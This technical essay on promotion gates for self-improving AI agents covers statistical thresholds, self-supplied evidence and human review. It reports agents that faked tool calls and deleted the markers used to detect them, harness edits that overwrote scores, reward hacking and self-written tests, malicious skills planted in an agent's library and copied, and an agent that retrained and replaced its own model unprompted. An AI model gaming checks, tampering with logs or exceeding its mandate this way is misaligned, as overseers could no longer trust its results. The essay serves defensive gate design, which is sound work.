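The limit on $D$ also applies to an average. With $\delta = 0.05$, the agent could start failing every task in a group that makes up 5% of the work it already handles and still meet the limit, provided everything else stayed the same. After each promotion, the gate needs new records of which tasks the agent fails, because the old records describe the previous version and were already used in choosing the new one.

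### A ceiling on what the rule can approve

A capable agent can reach a level at which this rule can approve nothing. Let $J$ be its average reward on a scale from 0 to 1, and $\varepsilon$ the total error in measuring rewards, changes and the failure rate. Cai and colleagues show that the rule can approve an improvement only if

$$J < 1 - (1-Z)\delta - \varepsilon.$$

Take an agent that solves 90% of its tasks, each marked simply right or wrong, so that $J = 0.90$ and $Z = 0.10$. If the gate allows a change of 0.05 on handled tasks and the total estimation error is 0.10, the ceiling is

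$$1 - 0.90 \times 0.05 - 0.10 = 0.855.$$

With these settings, the rule cannot approve any candidate once an agent solves about 85.7% of its tasks, and this agent already solves 90%. A candidate can add at most 0.10, by repairing every failure, but the rule subtracts 0.045 for possible losses and 0.10 for estimation error. It would therefore reject even a candidate that repaired every failure and broke nothing. With no estimation error, the limit would be about 95.2%, because the rule would still subtract the largest loss the threshold allows.

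An error of 0.10 isn't pessimistic for this method. Cai and colleagues calculate a total error of about 0.10 for a design with 2,000 stored tasks, 1,000 failed tasks and 20,000 runs of each agent on every task. That design would take roughly 100 million runs. Their formulas are very cautious because they hold for any distribution of rewards, and a real gate would need sharper statistics.

Lowering $\delta$ raises the ceiling, but noise then interferes with estimating $D$. An agent's results vary between runs, so even an identical copy appears to change the results on some tasks. With three runs of each version per task, this variation can inflate the estimate of $D$ by up to 0.41 under the theory's bound. Reducing the bound to 0.05 takes 200 runs.

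### Measuring the candidate's own losses

Cai and colleagues' alternative, the measured-margin rule, makes two changes. It counts only losses on handled tasks, so improvements there no longer count against a candidate, and it deducts the loss the gate has measured for this candidate instead of the full allowance. If $\hat{D}^-$ is the measured average loss and $\delta^-$ its limit, the rule promotes a candidate if $\hat{D}^- \le \delta^-$ and

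$$\hat{M} = \hat{L} - \varepsilon_L - (1-\hat{Z}+\varepsilon_Z)(\hat{D}^- + \varepsilon_D^-) > 0.$$

The guarantee has the same form, with $\hat{M}$ as the promised gain. With matching limits, this rule accepts every candidate the two-gate rule accepts and some that the two-gate rule rejects.

The measured-margin rule doesn't help the agent in the example while the total error stays at 0.10, because that error alone is at least as large as any gain still possible. It helps when measurement is more accurate. Suppose the total error falls to 0.02, the error in $\hat{L}$ is 0.01, and the agent solves 95% of its tasks. The agent is already above the two-gate ceiling of about 0.93, so the two-gate rule can approve nothing. A candidate that repairs four fifths of the failures and breaks nothing gains 0.04. The measured-margin rule deducts about 0.03 for error and accepts the candidate, with a guaranteed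 gain of about 0.01.

As an agent approaches a perfect score, the possible gains shrink, so the gate must measure more precisely. In the design Cai and colleagues analyse, halving the gap to a perfect score roughly quadruples both the number of tasks and the number of runs per task, so the total number of runs grows about sixteenfold. They also prove that any method with the same error control needs an amount of testing that, in the worst case, grows at least in inverse proportion to the gap.

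A small experiment shows that a cautious gate can miss many improvements. Three methods each proposed 96 changes to an agent that solves data-science coding problems. The gate accepted a change only if confidence bounds from 48 validation tasks met its targets. On separate audit tasks, between 26% and 39% of the proposals appeared to meet those targets, but the gate accepted only two of the 288. The uncertainty around these shares is wide, so some of the apparent successes were surely luck. Fresh runs confirmed that one rejected change was an improvement, raising the average score on the audit tasks by at least 5.6 points. Its estimated improvement on failed tasks had been 0.146, far above the required 0.05, but the lower confidence bound was 0.038.

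### Hardcoded or adaptive thresholds

Letting the gate adjust its own thresholds works for some purposes. It could require more occurrences as the number of agents grows, or more tasks as the remaining gains shrink. A hardcoded threshold stays the same, so the gate can go on making confident decisions long after the reasons for that threshold have disappeared.

Hardcoding the threshold has practical advantages, though. Users can predict what the gate will do, and an investigator can reconstruct an old decision from the threshold and the recorded scores. Most importantly, the system can't easily change the threshold, and Wu and colleagues' guarantee depends on that. Even when people change the test or the evaluator, the new version needs its own justification, because evidence collected under the old rule doesn't justify the change.

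Adaptive thresholds are risky because they often adjust to numbers that the system's own activity produces. Suppose a gate is set to accept one candidate in ten. If the agent starts proposing worse candidates, fewer pass, so the threshold drops until one in ten passes again. This can happen without the agent deliberately gaming the gate. Automatically raising the threshold is safer but can still stall the system, as the rising pass mark in WikiSkill shows.

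A formula fixed in advance avoids most of this. The shares in an error budget change with every test, but they depend only on a count that the system can't reduce. A rule that requires three occurrences per 1,000 tasks also adjusts to the size of the fleet. Builders should therefore hardcode the rule and let the threshold vary only with quantities that the system can't manipulate to lower the standard. People should reset all other thresholds on a schedule.

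### Recalibration by people

A team might review its thresholds every three months and whenever it changes the underlying model, gives the agent new authority or sees validation scores approach the maximum.

1. Collect new validation tasks from recent use, and keep them away from whatever proposes the candidates.
2. Run the current version and a fixed early version on them, to see what has improved or slipped.
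3. Test a sample of past candidates on the same tasks, including rejected ones, and compare what the old and proposed thresholds would have decided.
4. Write down the new thresholds and the reasons for them before looking at which waiting candidates would pass.
5. Apply them only to later tests, and record the version of the rule beside every decision.

Setting recalibration dates in advance matters because a team that chooses when to recalibrate will tend to do it just after the gate has rejected a change it wanted. Error budgets also add up across periods. Four quarterly budgets of 5% allow up to a 20% chance of a false promotion over the year, so keeping the yearly chance within 5% means giving each quarter 1.25%.

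People relax thresholds too, sometimes for good reasons. OpenClaw's lower minimum score, for example, may have corrected a gate that rejected too many useful notes. Commercial pressure can also lead companies to relax thresholds. A company that has promised to stop work whenever a safeguard is missing may drop the promise if its competitors carry on, arguing that by stopping alone it would lose its position without making anyone safer. That argument may be correct, but it isn't evidence that the system has become less dangerous.

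Loosening a threshold should therefore be harder than tightening it. One person could be allowed to tighten a threshold immediately, with the change kept or reversed at the next scheduled review. Loosening one should require test results, a second person's agreement and a written statement of whether the risk has fallen or the team has decided to accept more risk.

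## Keeping the system from supplying its own passing evidence

Even with carefully guarded thresholds, a team can be misled if the system under test writes the numbers that the gate compares with them. A recurrence count of three is only as reliable as the log behind it, and many agents keep their own logs. *Veritas* (2026), which describes a way to generate checkers for agent tasks, points out that a checker judges only the evidence a candidate leaves behind, not the task itself. If the checker has a flaw, an improvement loop will optimize candidates to exploit it.

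The table traces the common criteria back to whoever usually writes their evidence.

| Criterion | Usual writer of the evidence | How a worthless candidate can pass | Evidence the system can less easily supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrence count | The agent, in notes and summaries | A retelling counts as a new event | Event records from the server or tool runner |
| Distinct tasks | The agent, when it divides and names its work | One job becomes three tasks | Request numbers issued outside the agent |
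| Confidence score | A formula fed by the agent's counts | It rises with the inflated counts | Results of later runs with and without the pattern |
| Self-written tests | The agent | The tests share the candidate's mistake | Hidden tasks that somebody else wrote |
| Model judge | A model reading the agent's output | The output exploits the judge's weaknesses | Exact checks of the resulting files or accounts |
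| Logs | The agent's own code | An edit alters or stops the recording | Logs kept by a separate process and account |

Such evidence can distort a gate's decision in three ways. The system's records may feed back into its counts by accident, the search for higher scores may find a change that raises only the score, or outsiders may plant material that the agent mistakes for its own work. These problems need different defences, since better bookkeeping stops a note from being counted twice but doesn't stop a malicious skill.

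### One timeout, counted three times

Suppose a gate requires three occurrences in two tasks within 30 days, and the coding agent meets exactly one package-server timeout.

| Day | What happens | Occurrences in the log | Actual timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | A download times out once, the second attempt works, and the agent writes a note | 1 | 1 |
| Tuesday | In another task, the agent looks up its notes on downloads and repeats the advice in its summary | 2 | 1 |
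| Friday | The agent reviews the week's summaries and lists timeouts as a recurring problem | 3 | 1 |

By Friday the retry rule meets all three requirements. Nobody has cheated, and the first two records are accurate. The gate has counted mentions instead of events. If each record carries an identifier for the event it came from, the gate can count the distinct origins,

$$N = \left|\{\text{origin}(r_1), \dots, \text{origin}(r_n)\}\right|,$$

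which is 1 here, although $n$ is 3.

Identifiers don't help once the note changes what the agent does. The agent may then retry every slow download, and most of those downloads will succeed, as they would have if it had waited. Each success is a new event with its own origin, so the count is correct, but the agent produced this support for the rule by following it. To find out whether the rule helps, the builders have to withhold it from a random share of tasks and compare the results.

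OpenClaw blocks part of this loop. When its dreaming process reads old sessions for new material, it first removes text that the software marked as recalled from memory, so the agent can't learn the same snippet again as a new note. It also reads only interactive sessions, which excludes scheduled jobs and helper agents' work.

The removal depends on the marking, though. If the agent paraphrases a recalled note, as in Tuesday's summary, the new sentence may carry no mark. OpenClaw also still requires several recalls before promotion, so an agent that words its own searches influences the count. Notes that turn up in the earlier phases of dreaming get a small score boost, which comes from the system's own processing and not from any new event in the world.

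SOMA takes a similar precaution. The component that looks for patterns across agents skips any entry tagged as synthesized, so it can't build a new proposal on its own earlier output. Another component doesn't propose links between entries it created. Every component also stops after creating 100 entries in a run, which limits the damage from a runaway loop but doesn't detect one.

SOMA's exclusion covers what its components write, but an enforced policy also changes what the agents do. Once SOMA requires every agent to cap retries at three, the agents' records will show that cap without carrying a "synthesized" tag. A later search for patterns would find strong agreement among the agents, even though the policy forced it. Builders could tag each run with the policies in force and not count it as evidence for those policies.

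### Raising the score without solving the problem

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that keeps an archive of coding agents, lets them rewrite their own code and scores each new version on coding tasks. In long sessions the underlying model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, sometimes fabricated tool use. It wrote out a command and a plausible result, such as a list of passing tests, without running anything. In a side experiment, the researchers replaced the coding score with one that rewarded agents that stopped doing this.

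To detect fabricated tool calls, the agent's code put markers in the log at each real call. A check looked for those markers in the model's ordinary text, where they would appear if the model was imitating a call. Each agent attempted three tasks, and the highest possible score was 2. Over 150 rounds, one agent reached 1.67 through changes that did reduce fabrication. Another reached 2.0 after only two modifications in its line of descent, but it had removed the markers, despite an instruction not to change them. It was still fabricating calls, and the check could no longer detect them.

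Zhang and colleagues had hidden the checking code from the agents during modification. They saw more of this behaviour when they left the code visible, so hiding it helped but wasn't enough. They also kept the rule for choosing which versions to build on fixed and outside the agents' code, so the agents couldn't change it. But part of the evidence came from a file that the agent could edit. If a separate program had recorded the tool calls, the check could have compared that record with the model's claims, even if the agent had altered its own log.

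That case involved one agent in one run. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) looked for similar changes in the published records of five systems. It counted a change as tampering if it broke an obligation such as recording results accurately, keeping to permitted data or testing every required case. In the paper's illustration, two lines in a mostly harmless edit overwrite the measured accuracy with a perfect score before the program saves it.

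| System | Rounds with at least one finding | Average findings carried by the final best agent |
|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | Records too incomplete to tell |
| HyperAgents | 73.6% | 5.2 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 63.1% | 3.5 |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 1.0 |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.3 |

Four of the systems rewrite agents or their workflows. ScientistOne, which automates research, only edits its workspace. In the two systems with the longest runs, some findings from the first ten rounds survived selection by score and were still in the final agent after 80 to 100 rounds.

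These percentages reflect findings by a language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, not confirmed cheating. In a test with known answers, it found 74.9% of the tampering the researchers had planted and wrongly flagged 6.3% of matched harmless edits. It would flag something in about 48% of clean changes containing ten edits as easy to mistake as those, if its errors were independent ($1 - 0.937^{10} \approx 0.48$). Ordinary edits are probably easier to clear, because the researchers put the harmless ones in the same places as the tampering and gave them the same apparent purpose. The definition also ignores intent. Nearly half of the findings for AFlow concerned results attributed to the wrong source or version, which may be carelessness, though a gate that uses the wrong version's score will still decide wrongly.

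*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), however, found less reward hacking in later versions of an agent that rewrites its own harness. Reward hacking means raising a measured score without improving what the score is supposed to measure. The tests were 38 combinations of programming task and training context, from a family of tasks that was not used in selection. The starting agent hacked the reward in 55% of them, a later version in 39% and a still later one in 32%. An agent designed by people did so in 39%.

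The fall from 55% to 32% is a difference of nine combinations out of 38, so its size is uncertain, and the researchers can't tell which rewrites caused it. Still, it is evidence against the idea that selecting agents by score must make them more inclined to cheat. But even at 32%, a gate that relied on the agent's visible score would often be wrong.

An evaluation's result can also depend on how it scores cheating. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR scored attempts in which the model had cheated. If a gate's threshold fell between those figures, that choice would decide whether the model passed. A gate's written rule should therefore specify,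 before anyone sees the results, how to score detected cheating. Counting it as a failure is the sensible default, because the run gives no evidence that the system can do the task.

### Tests and judges that share the agent's mistakes

An agent that writes its own tests can give itself high scores without tampering with anything. In *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026) had seven language models write programs to play five Atari games. In each of ten rounds, a model could rewrite both its program and the tests for it. The researchers also ran a hidden evaluation under slightly altered conditions, such as a game that sometimes repeated the previous move, and never showed the models the results.

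In all 35 combinations of model and game, the final program scored at least 0.70 out of 1 on the model's own tests. In 15 of them, it played the game worse than random play. For example, GPT-5.5's program for Seaquest scored 1.00 on the model's tests but zero points in the game, where random play earns about 68.

Some models never found a good strategy. Others found one but later overwrote it, while their tests changed along with the program and kept passing. A gate that relied on those tests would have approved the worse program. The comparison is demanding because the hidden conditions differed from the ones the models could practise on, but deployed agents also face conditions that their own tests leave out.

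If a model judge makes the decision, its biases can affect the result. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026), which develops agents and their evaluators together, summarizes research showing that such judges favour answers in certain positions, longer answers and their own output. The preference for their own output is stronger in models that are better at recognizing it, and it persists even when that output is worse. If a skill and its judge come from the same model, a high mark may partly reflect this preference.

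Training can expose weaknesses in a judge that its designers missed. During experiments with *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for agents in changing environments, an agent learned to fill its answers with increasingly complex code-like text, which overwhelmed the model judge and produced false passes. Adding a general style check stopped this behaviour. The researchers also tested the verifier by altering correct solutions in ways known to keep or destroy their correctness, then checking whether its verdicts were right. Builders of a gate can test any judge this way before relying on it. The test covers only the alterations somebody thought of, so the team should add each false pass they later discover.

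### Skills that carry an outsider's code

An agent can also pick up evidence, and whole candidates, from people who want it to misbehave. *EVOMAL* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested a coding agent that retrieves skills from a shared library, reads them as examples and writes a new skill for each task. The researchers put eight malicious skills among 232 ordinary ones. The agent never ran the planted skills, but it could copy their harmful code into its own skills, which it then stored and ran.

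It did so on 20.3% to 41.8% of 153 software tasks, depending on which of six models it used. The rate is the product of two steps. A planted skill was among the five that the agent retrieved for 78.4% of tasks. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the model that copied most, reproduced the harmful pattern in 53.3% of those cases:

$$0.784 \times 0.533 \approx 0.418.$$

The planted skills presented the harmful code as boilerplate that every skill had to include. Without that framing, DeepSeek-V4-Pro still copied the code on 11.1% of tasks by imitating what it had read. Nearly every copy ran in a sealed test environment with fake credentials.

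When the planted skills' descriptions targeted one kind of task, the rate reached 86.7% (13 of 15 tasks) for one model. Skills with the harmful code removed scored 46.7% on the same measure, so ordinary copying accounts for much of the 86.7%. The researchers also chose tasks that suit tool-writing and had the agent write a tool every time. Across the benchmark's full 500 tasks, the rate for DeepSeek-V4-Pro was 25.8%.

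This kind of copying makes recurrence less reliable as evidence. The agents produced between 31 and 64 new malicious skills over the 153 tasks, under names they chose themselves. The experiment had no promotion gate, but a gate that required three occurrences in two tasks would have counted those copies as broad agreement, although they all came from one attacker. Tracing the copies to a common origin requires a record of what the agent had read when it wrote each skill.

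### Why deleting the original may not help

Wu and colleagues then removed the planted skills after the first round and let the agent's own skills gradually replace the rest of the library. With Qwen3-Coder-Next, the copying rate was still 68% in round five. Copying persisted with three of the six models, fell back to the baseline at once with two others, and declined slowly with the last.

The researchers explain the difference with a formula of the kind that epidemiologists use. The expected number of new malicious skills that one malicious skill produces in a round is

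$$\rho = c \cdot q \cdot \phi,$$

where $c$ is the chance that the agent copies the code after retrieving the skill, $q$ is the number of times it retrieves the skill in a round, and $\phi$ is the share of newly written skills that stay in the library. The infection tends to grow if $\rho$ is above 1 and die out if it is below. Suppose the agent retrieves each malicious skill six times a round, copies it half the time and keeps half of what it writes. Then $\rho = 0.5 \times 6 \times 0.5 = 1.5$. A gate that rejected half of the malicious copies would lower $\phi$ for them to 0.25 and $\rho$ to 0.75. Even a leaky gate can therefore stop the spread, though it won't prevent all harm along the way.

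The formula is only a rough guide. It predicted that the infection would sustain itself in DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which copied more readily than Gemma 4, but the infection collapsed there. DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote skills for such narrow tasks that the agent rarely retrieved them again, and similar copies crowded one another out. Gemma 4 wrote more general helpers, which the agent kept retrieving.

Ordinary screening did badly against the copies. A list of the planted names caught none of 275 malicious skills that agents had written. A code scanner caught 85% but also flagged 19% of the agents' clean skills. A small change to the harmful code cut the scanner's detection rate to 7%.

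The researchers' main defence is a four-line instruction telling the agent to treat demands to reproduce boilerplate as untrusted and refuse them. It reduced the copying rate in the main attack to 1.8% or less for every model. The highest remaining rate anywhere was 6.7%, or one task in 15, and the agents completed about as many tasks as before. The instruction also worked against several reworded attacks, but it still depends on the model following it. Without the line on refusing boilerplate, the copying rate rose towards its undefended level. With the full instruction, some models also copied fewer harmless helpers.

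*EvoSkill Injection* (2026), a study of attacks on agents that generate skills, gives weaker support for using instructions as a defence. Two prompts that told agents to verify skills or resolve conflicts between skills reduced harmful answers and increased refusals, but did not stop the agents from creating, storing or developing malicious skills. Those prompts acted when the agent answered, whereas the EVOMAL instruction acts when the agent writes. A promotion gate should therefore examine a skill before it enters the library, even if the agent has good defences when it uses the skill.

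Wu and colleagues also propose a stricter barrier, a quarantine for everything the agent writes. It is in effect a promotion gate that requires approval for every skill, because the agent can retrieve only skills that a trusted curator has signed and cannot forge the signature. They prove that this stops copies from spreading without review, whatever model the agent uses. The quarantine doesn't help if the curator signs a malicious skill, and it reduces the benefit of self-modification, because the agent can't reuse what it has learned until somebody has read it.

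### Provenance rules and leaked answers

OpenClaw applies a weaker version of this barrier to notes. It removes candidates whose recorded provenance is "untrusted" or "system" after they have met the score and count thresholds, but before a model decides how to merge them into long-term memory. It treats imported session files as untrusted even if they list the right owner, because whoever supplied the files could have written that name.

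Notes that the agent itself derived still pass. Chen and colleagues describe how information can move from a tool's output to a summary and then to a workflow rule, and its source can be lost at each step. Suppose an agent summarizes a hostile web page. If the software labels the summary as the agent's own work, it looks safe. Labeling it by everything the agent had been reading would mark it as untrusted. This second method is much safer, but an agent that browses the web all day would have few trusted notes left. A reasonable compromise is to accept such notes as facts for one project and require a person's approval before they become instructions.

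The team's own test answers can also end up in a candidate. *HarnessEvolve* (Jiang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) has an agent attempt each training task a second time, now given the correct answer. A separate optimizer compares the failed attempt with the successful one to find where the agent went wrong, then edits the agent's harness. This makes diagnosis much easier, but an optimizer that has seen the answers can write them into the instructions.

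Two checks guard against this before any performance test. A separate judge model scores each edited file from 0 to 1 for leaked questions and answers, and the gate rejects the edit if the score exceeds 0.8. The gate also rejects any edit that adds more than five worked examples to a file. A candidate that passes both checks must then do at least as well as the current version on the latest 40 tasks, and it may lose no more than 2.5 percentage points (one task in 40) on each of the two previous batches.

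Without the leak and example checks, accuracy on a set of questions about telecom networks fell from 86.9% to 80.1%. The drop supports the idea that memorized answers can displace general lessons, but it comes from one dataset and one model. The researchers also removed both checks together, so how much the judge contributed is unknown.

The judge checks for text taken from failed tasks. A shortcut that suits only the training tasks, without repeating any of their answers, could pass this check. The gate also gives the optimizer the reason for each rejection and allows up to three revisions, which helps it hide a leak as much as it helps it remove one. Jiang and colleagues separate the judge from the optimizer so that no component approves its own work. If both run on the same model, they may miss the same problems, so an exact search for the test answers in the edited files would be an easy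 addition.

### Evidence outside the system's write access

Guo and colleagues' remedy leaves the agent's tests in place but takes away their power to decide. Before each change, a program outside the agent runs the old and new versions on hidden games and accepts the new one unless it does clearly worse. If $b$ is the old version's score on these games and $c$ the new one's, the rule is

$$c \ge b - \max(\delta_{\min},\, \rho\,|b|),$$

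where $\delta_{\min}$ is a fixed allowance for noise and $\rho$ (here unrelated to the spread of skills) is an allowance that grows with the score. The agent learns only whether the change passed. After a rejection, the program and its tests both return to their previous versions.

This audit raised the average final score of six models on the game Breakout from 9.1 to 21.5. When the researchers showed the models the audit's scores, the average was 15.4, which is further evidence for telling the optimizer only whether it passed or failed. In three other games, the audit improved the result in nine of twelve comparisons and left two unchanged. The results vary a lot between runs. The best Breakout average, 35.1, has a half-range of 26.

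An outside audit can still accept a worse program. In one run it accepted a program whose audit score had risen from 12.7 to 14.2 but whose score in the separate final evaluation had fallen from 17.6 to 13.8. Guo and colleagues conclude that the audit prevents large losses but doesn't guarantee steady improvement.

Some researchers let the evaluator improve too, so that it can keep up with better agents. According to *VeriEvolve* (2026), such systems still check each new evaluator against something external. The Red Queen Gödel Machine keeps its evaluator frozen for a period and replaces it only if a challenger does better on held-out cases with known answers. Another system lets agents change their benchmark but keeps a formal proof checker fixed. *VeriEvolve* builds its own evaluators and then uses an existing benchmark's checker to decide which to admit. A gate can therefore rely heavily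 on learned judges, as long as they are selected using a check that the system cannot rewrite.

The ban on a system changing its own gate, tests or logs works only if account permissions enforce it. Putting the ban in the agent's instructions is not enough, as the removed markers showed. Software checks on which component is writing need the same protection. For example, SOMA accepts new canon entries only from a component named "governance", but this is a safeguard only if other components can't use that name.

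Write protection stops an agent from editing the event log, but the agent can still cause the logged events, for example by choosing easy tasks or retrying calls that didn't need it. A gate also can't screen changes that are never submitted to it. TechRadar's *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction* reports that in a 2026 test by the security lab Irregular, a coding agent told to fix an application's wrong answers retrained and replaced the model behind both the application and itself, without being told to.

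### When another criterion adds no protection

Builders often add a second criterion when they distrust the first. Guo and colleagues tried this with the Atari programs. One version of their system let the models change their tests only by making them stricter, and another required the tests to distinguish the new program from a trivial one. A stricter test can still measure the wrong thing, and without any outside check, the average Breakout score was 7.3 under the first rule and 6.1 under the second, below the 9.1 that the models reached with no rule.

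In a smaller comparison, a gate helped even when it used the model's own tests. Four models received the same number of attempts under each rule. The average was 7.7 with no gate, 13.9 with a gate that used the model's own tests and kept the old version after a failure, and 15.4 with the outside audit. Most of the gain came from being able to refuse a change at all.

The same paper states a limit that explains when extra criteria fail. Let $\alpha$ be the chance that a gate rejects a good candidate and $\beta$ the chance that it accepts a bad one. If the gate uses only evidence visible to the agent, then

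$$\alpha + \beta \ge 1 - TV,$$

where $TV$, the total variation distance, measures how differently good and bad candidates appear in that evidence. It is 0 if they look identical and 1 if the evidence always tells them apart. Suppose 95% of good candidates and 85% of bad ones pass the agent's own tests, and nothing else distinguishes them. Then $TV$ is 0.10, and the two error rates must add up to at least 90%. Accepting every candidate that passes gives 5% and 85%. A second criterion calculated from the same test results can't raise $TV$, because it only rearranges information that the gate already had.

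Even criteria that normally err independently share a weakness if they read the same log. Take the gate from the opening section, whose criteria each pass 90% of good candidates and 30% of bad ones, and suppose that in 5% of cases something corrupts the log so that every criterion based on it passes. With $n$ such criteria, the chance that a bad candidate passes is

$$0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.3^n,$$

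which never falls below 5%, however many criteria the builders add. For ten good candidates and ninety bad ones, the average results are as follows.

| Criteria | Good candidates promoted | Bad candidates promoted | Share of promotions that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, from the shared log | 9.1 | 30.2 | 77% |
| Three, from the shared log | 7.4 | 6.8 | 48% |
| Six, from the shared log | 5.5 | 4.6 | 45% |
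| Three from the shared log and one from a separate source | 6.7 | 2.0 | 23% |

With six criteria instead of three, the gate rejects about two more good candidates, and the share of false promotions barely changes. One criterion of the same quality from a separate source halves that share. More criteria therefore make a gate safer only to the extent that their evidence fails independently.

Builders can measure this dependence by corrupting each source in a test copy of the system and counting how many criteria change their result. They might duplicate one event in the log, replace the model judge with one that always approves, or add a harmless marked skill to the library. If corrupting one file turns four failures into four passes, the four criteria listed in the gate's documentation amount to one safeguard. The test should also cover any human approval, because a reviewer who sees only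 the agent's summary of a change is relying on evidence that the agent wrote.

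## Running human review so that approval carries information

A person's approval is informative only if reviewers reject harmful candidates more often than harmless ones. To do that, they usually need to know something the tests don't cover. For example, they might know that the company will retire the package server next month, which would leave the retry rule without a purpose, or that the support team has promised to phone customers before anyone repeats a charge.

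When an automated test is weak, it makes sense to try writing a better one before asking a person to review the update. *DoppelVet* (2026) reports that some updates to self-modifying agents produce identical evidence for the agent's own verifier but differ in safety. It describes a safety check that automatically builds an alternative update the verifier can't distinguish from the candidate, runs both from the same starting state and compares the results.

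A reviewer who only confirms that the scores clear the thresholds repeats a comparison the software has already made, so the approval adds no information. The same is true if the reviewer can't follow the change or would approve any change.

### Evidence from single actions

Anthropic's Claude Code can ask its user for approval before it runs a command or edits a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests, and its later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. These rates don't prove that users were careless, because if 2% of requests were harmful, a perfect reviewer would still approve 98%.

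To find out how often people catch a bad request, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

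Suppose that 2% of requests are harmful, that users approve 97% of the harmless ones, and that they approve harmful ones as often as the testers did. The share of approved requests that are harmful is then

$$\frac{0.02 \times 0.864}{0.02 \times 0.864 + 0.98 \times 0.97} \approx 0.018.$$

Approval reduced the risk from 2% to 1.8%, but this calculation combines two groups, and the testers had no code of their own to lose. Anthropic also published the study to justify making its classifier the default. Even if real users caught dangerous commands three times as often as the testers, they would still miss more than half of them.

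Part of the problem is that reviewers may not see what led to a request. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested requests that look harmless without that history. In one, a user allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, so a reviewer can spot the problem only from the file's history.

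Eighty unpaid volunteers, 20 for each display, made 12 decisions each. Half of the requests were unsafe.

| What reviewers saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact tool arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The arguments, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
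| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. The effect of the last step, which only rearranged those facts, is uncertain. The adjusted difference was a reduction of 7.9 points, with a 95% interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. The rearrangement didn't help with violations that ran through several intermediate files, where reviewers approved seven of 30 unsafe requests with each display. Reviewers who see far fewer unsafe requests may also be less alert than these volunteers.

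These findings apply only partly to learned patterns. A permission prompt interrupts someone who wants the agent to get on with the job, whereas a gate's reviewer can set aside time. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, and a plan is more like a candidate than a single command is, because it is a text about future work. But many of those rejections may only mean that the user wanted something different. Candidates are harder to review than commands in one respect, because their effects depend on later tasks that nobody has listed.

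### Evidence from code review

Code more closely resembles a candidate that an agent saves as a tool or script. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a software company whose chief technology officer had asked engineers to double their output with AI. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3. The total number of pull requests roughly tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer's load doubled.

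The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Each reviewer's approvals without comment roughly doubled. Meanwhile, automated review spread from about 19% of pull requests to 84%. The number of approvals alone would not have shown this change in what an approval meant.

Merge and revert rates stayed flat, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality and may mean that some of the lost review had added little. But a revert happens only after somebody notices a fault, and He and colleagues had no data on incidents or long-term maintenance. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) also finds a decline beyond this company, with a general trend towards less human review in the public AI repositories of 224 organizations as signs of AI automation increase.

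A controlled experiment shows that people miss faults even when they have time. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each used a coding agent for six Python tasks. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the visible checks didn't catch. Participants were told beforehand that the checks covered only basic functions, but they fixed the defect in only 28 of 71 tasks. In 79% of the tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Asking reviewers whether they are sure is therefore a poor safeguard.

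Reviewing code carefully may not make people much more careful with other approvals. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of 202 developers, found that 61% of those who carefully reviewed most agent-written code often approved some type of action without a close look. The figure was 67% among the other developers, but chance could easily explain the difference. None of these studies asked people to judge learned patterns, so the numbers are a reason for a team to measure its own reviewers.

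### A week's queue

Suppose a gate sends 200 candidates a week to human reviewers, and each takes ten minutes to review. The reviews take about 33 hours, most of one person's working week. If 2% of the candidates are harmful, four arrive each week. If reviewers catch half of those, two get through each week, or about 100 a year.

A numeric filter ahead of review reduces the load. If $h$ harmful candidates arrive, the filter removes a share $f$ of them and reviewers catch a share $r$ of the rest, the number that get through is

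$$h(1-f)(1-r).$$

The table compares two filters that each remove 140 of the 200 candidates.

| Filter | Weekly reading | Harmful candidates in the queue | Get through if reviewers catch half | Get through if they catch a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 hours | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Removes 140 harmless ones | 10 hours | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Removes 138 harmless and 2 harmful | 10 hours | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |

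The first filter might be a usefulness test, which can let every harmful candidate through. It saves 23 hours. But if reviewers start to trust whatever passes it and their catch rate falls from a half to a quarter, three harmful changes get through instead of two. The second filter is still worth having unless reviewers stop catching any harmful changes.

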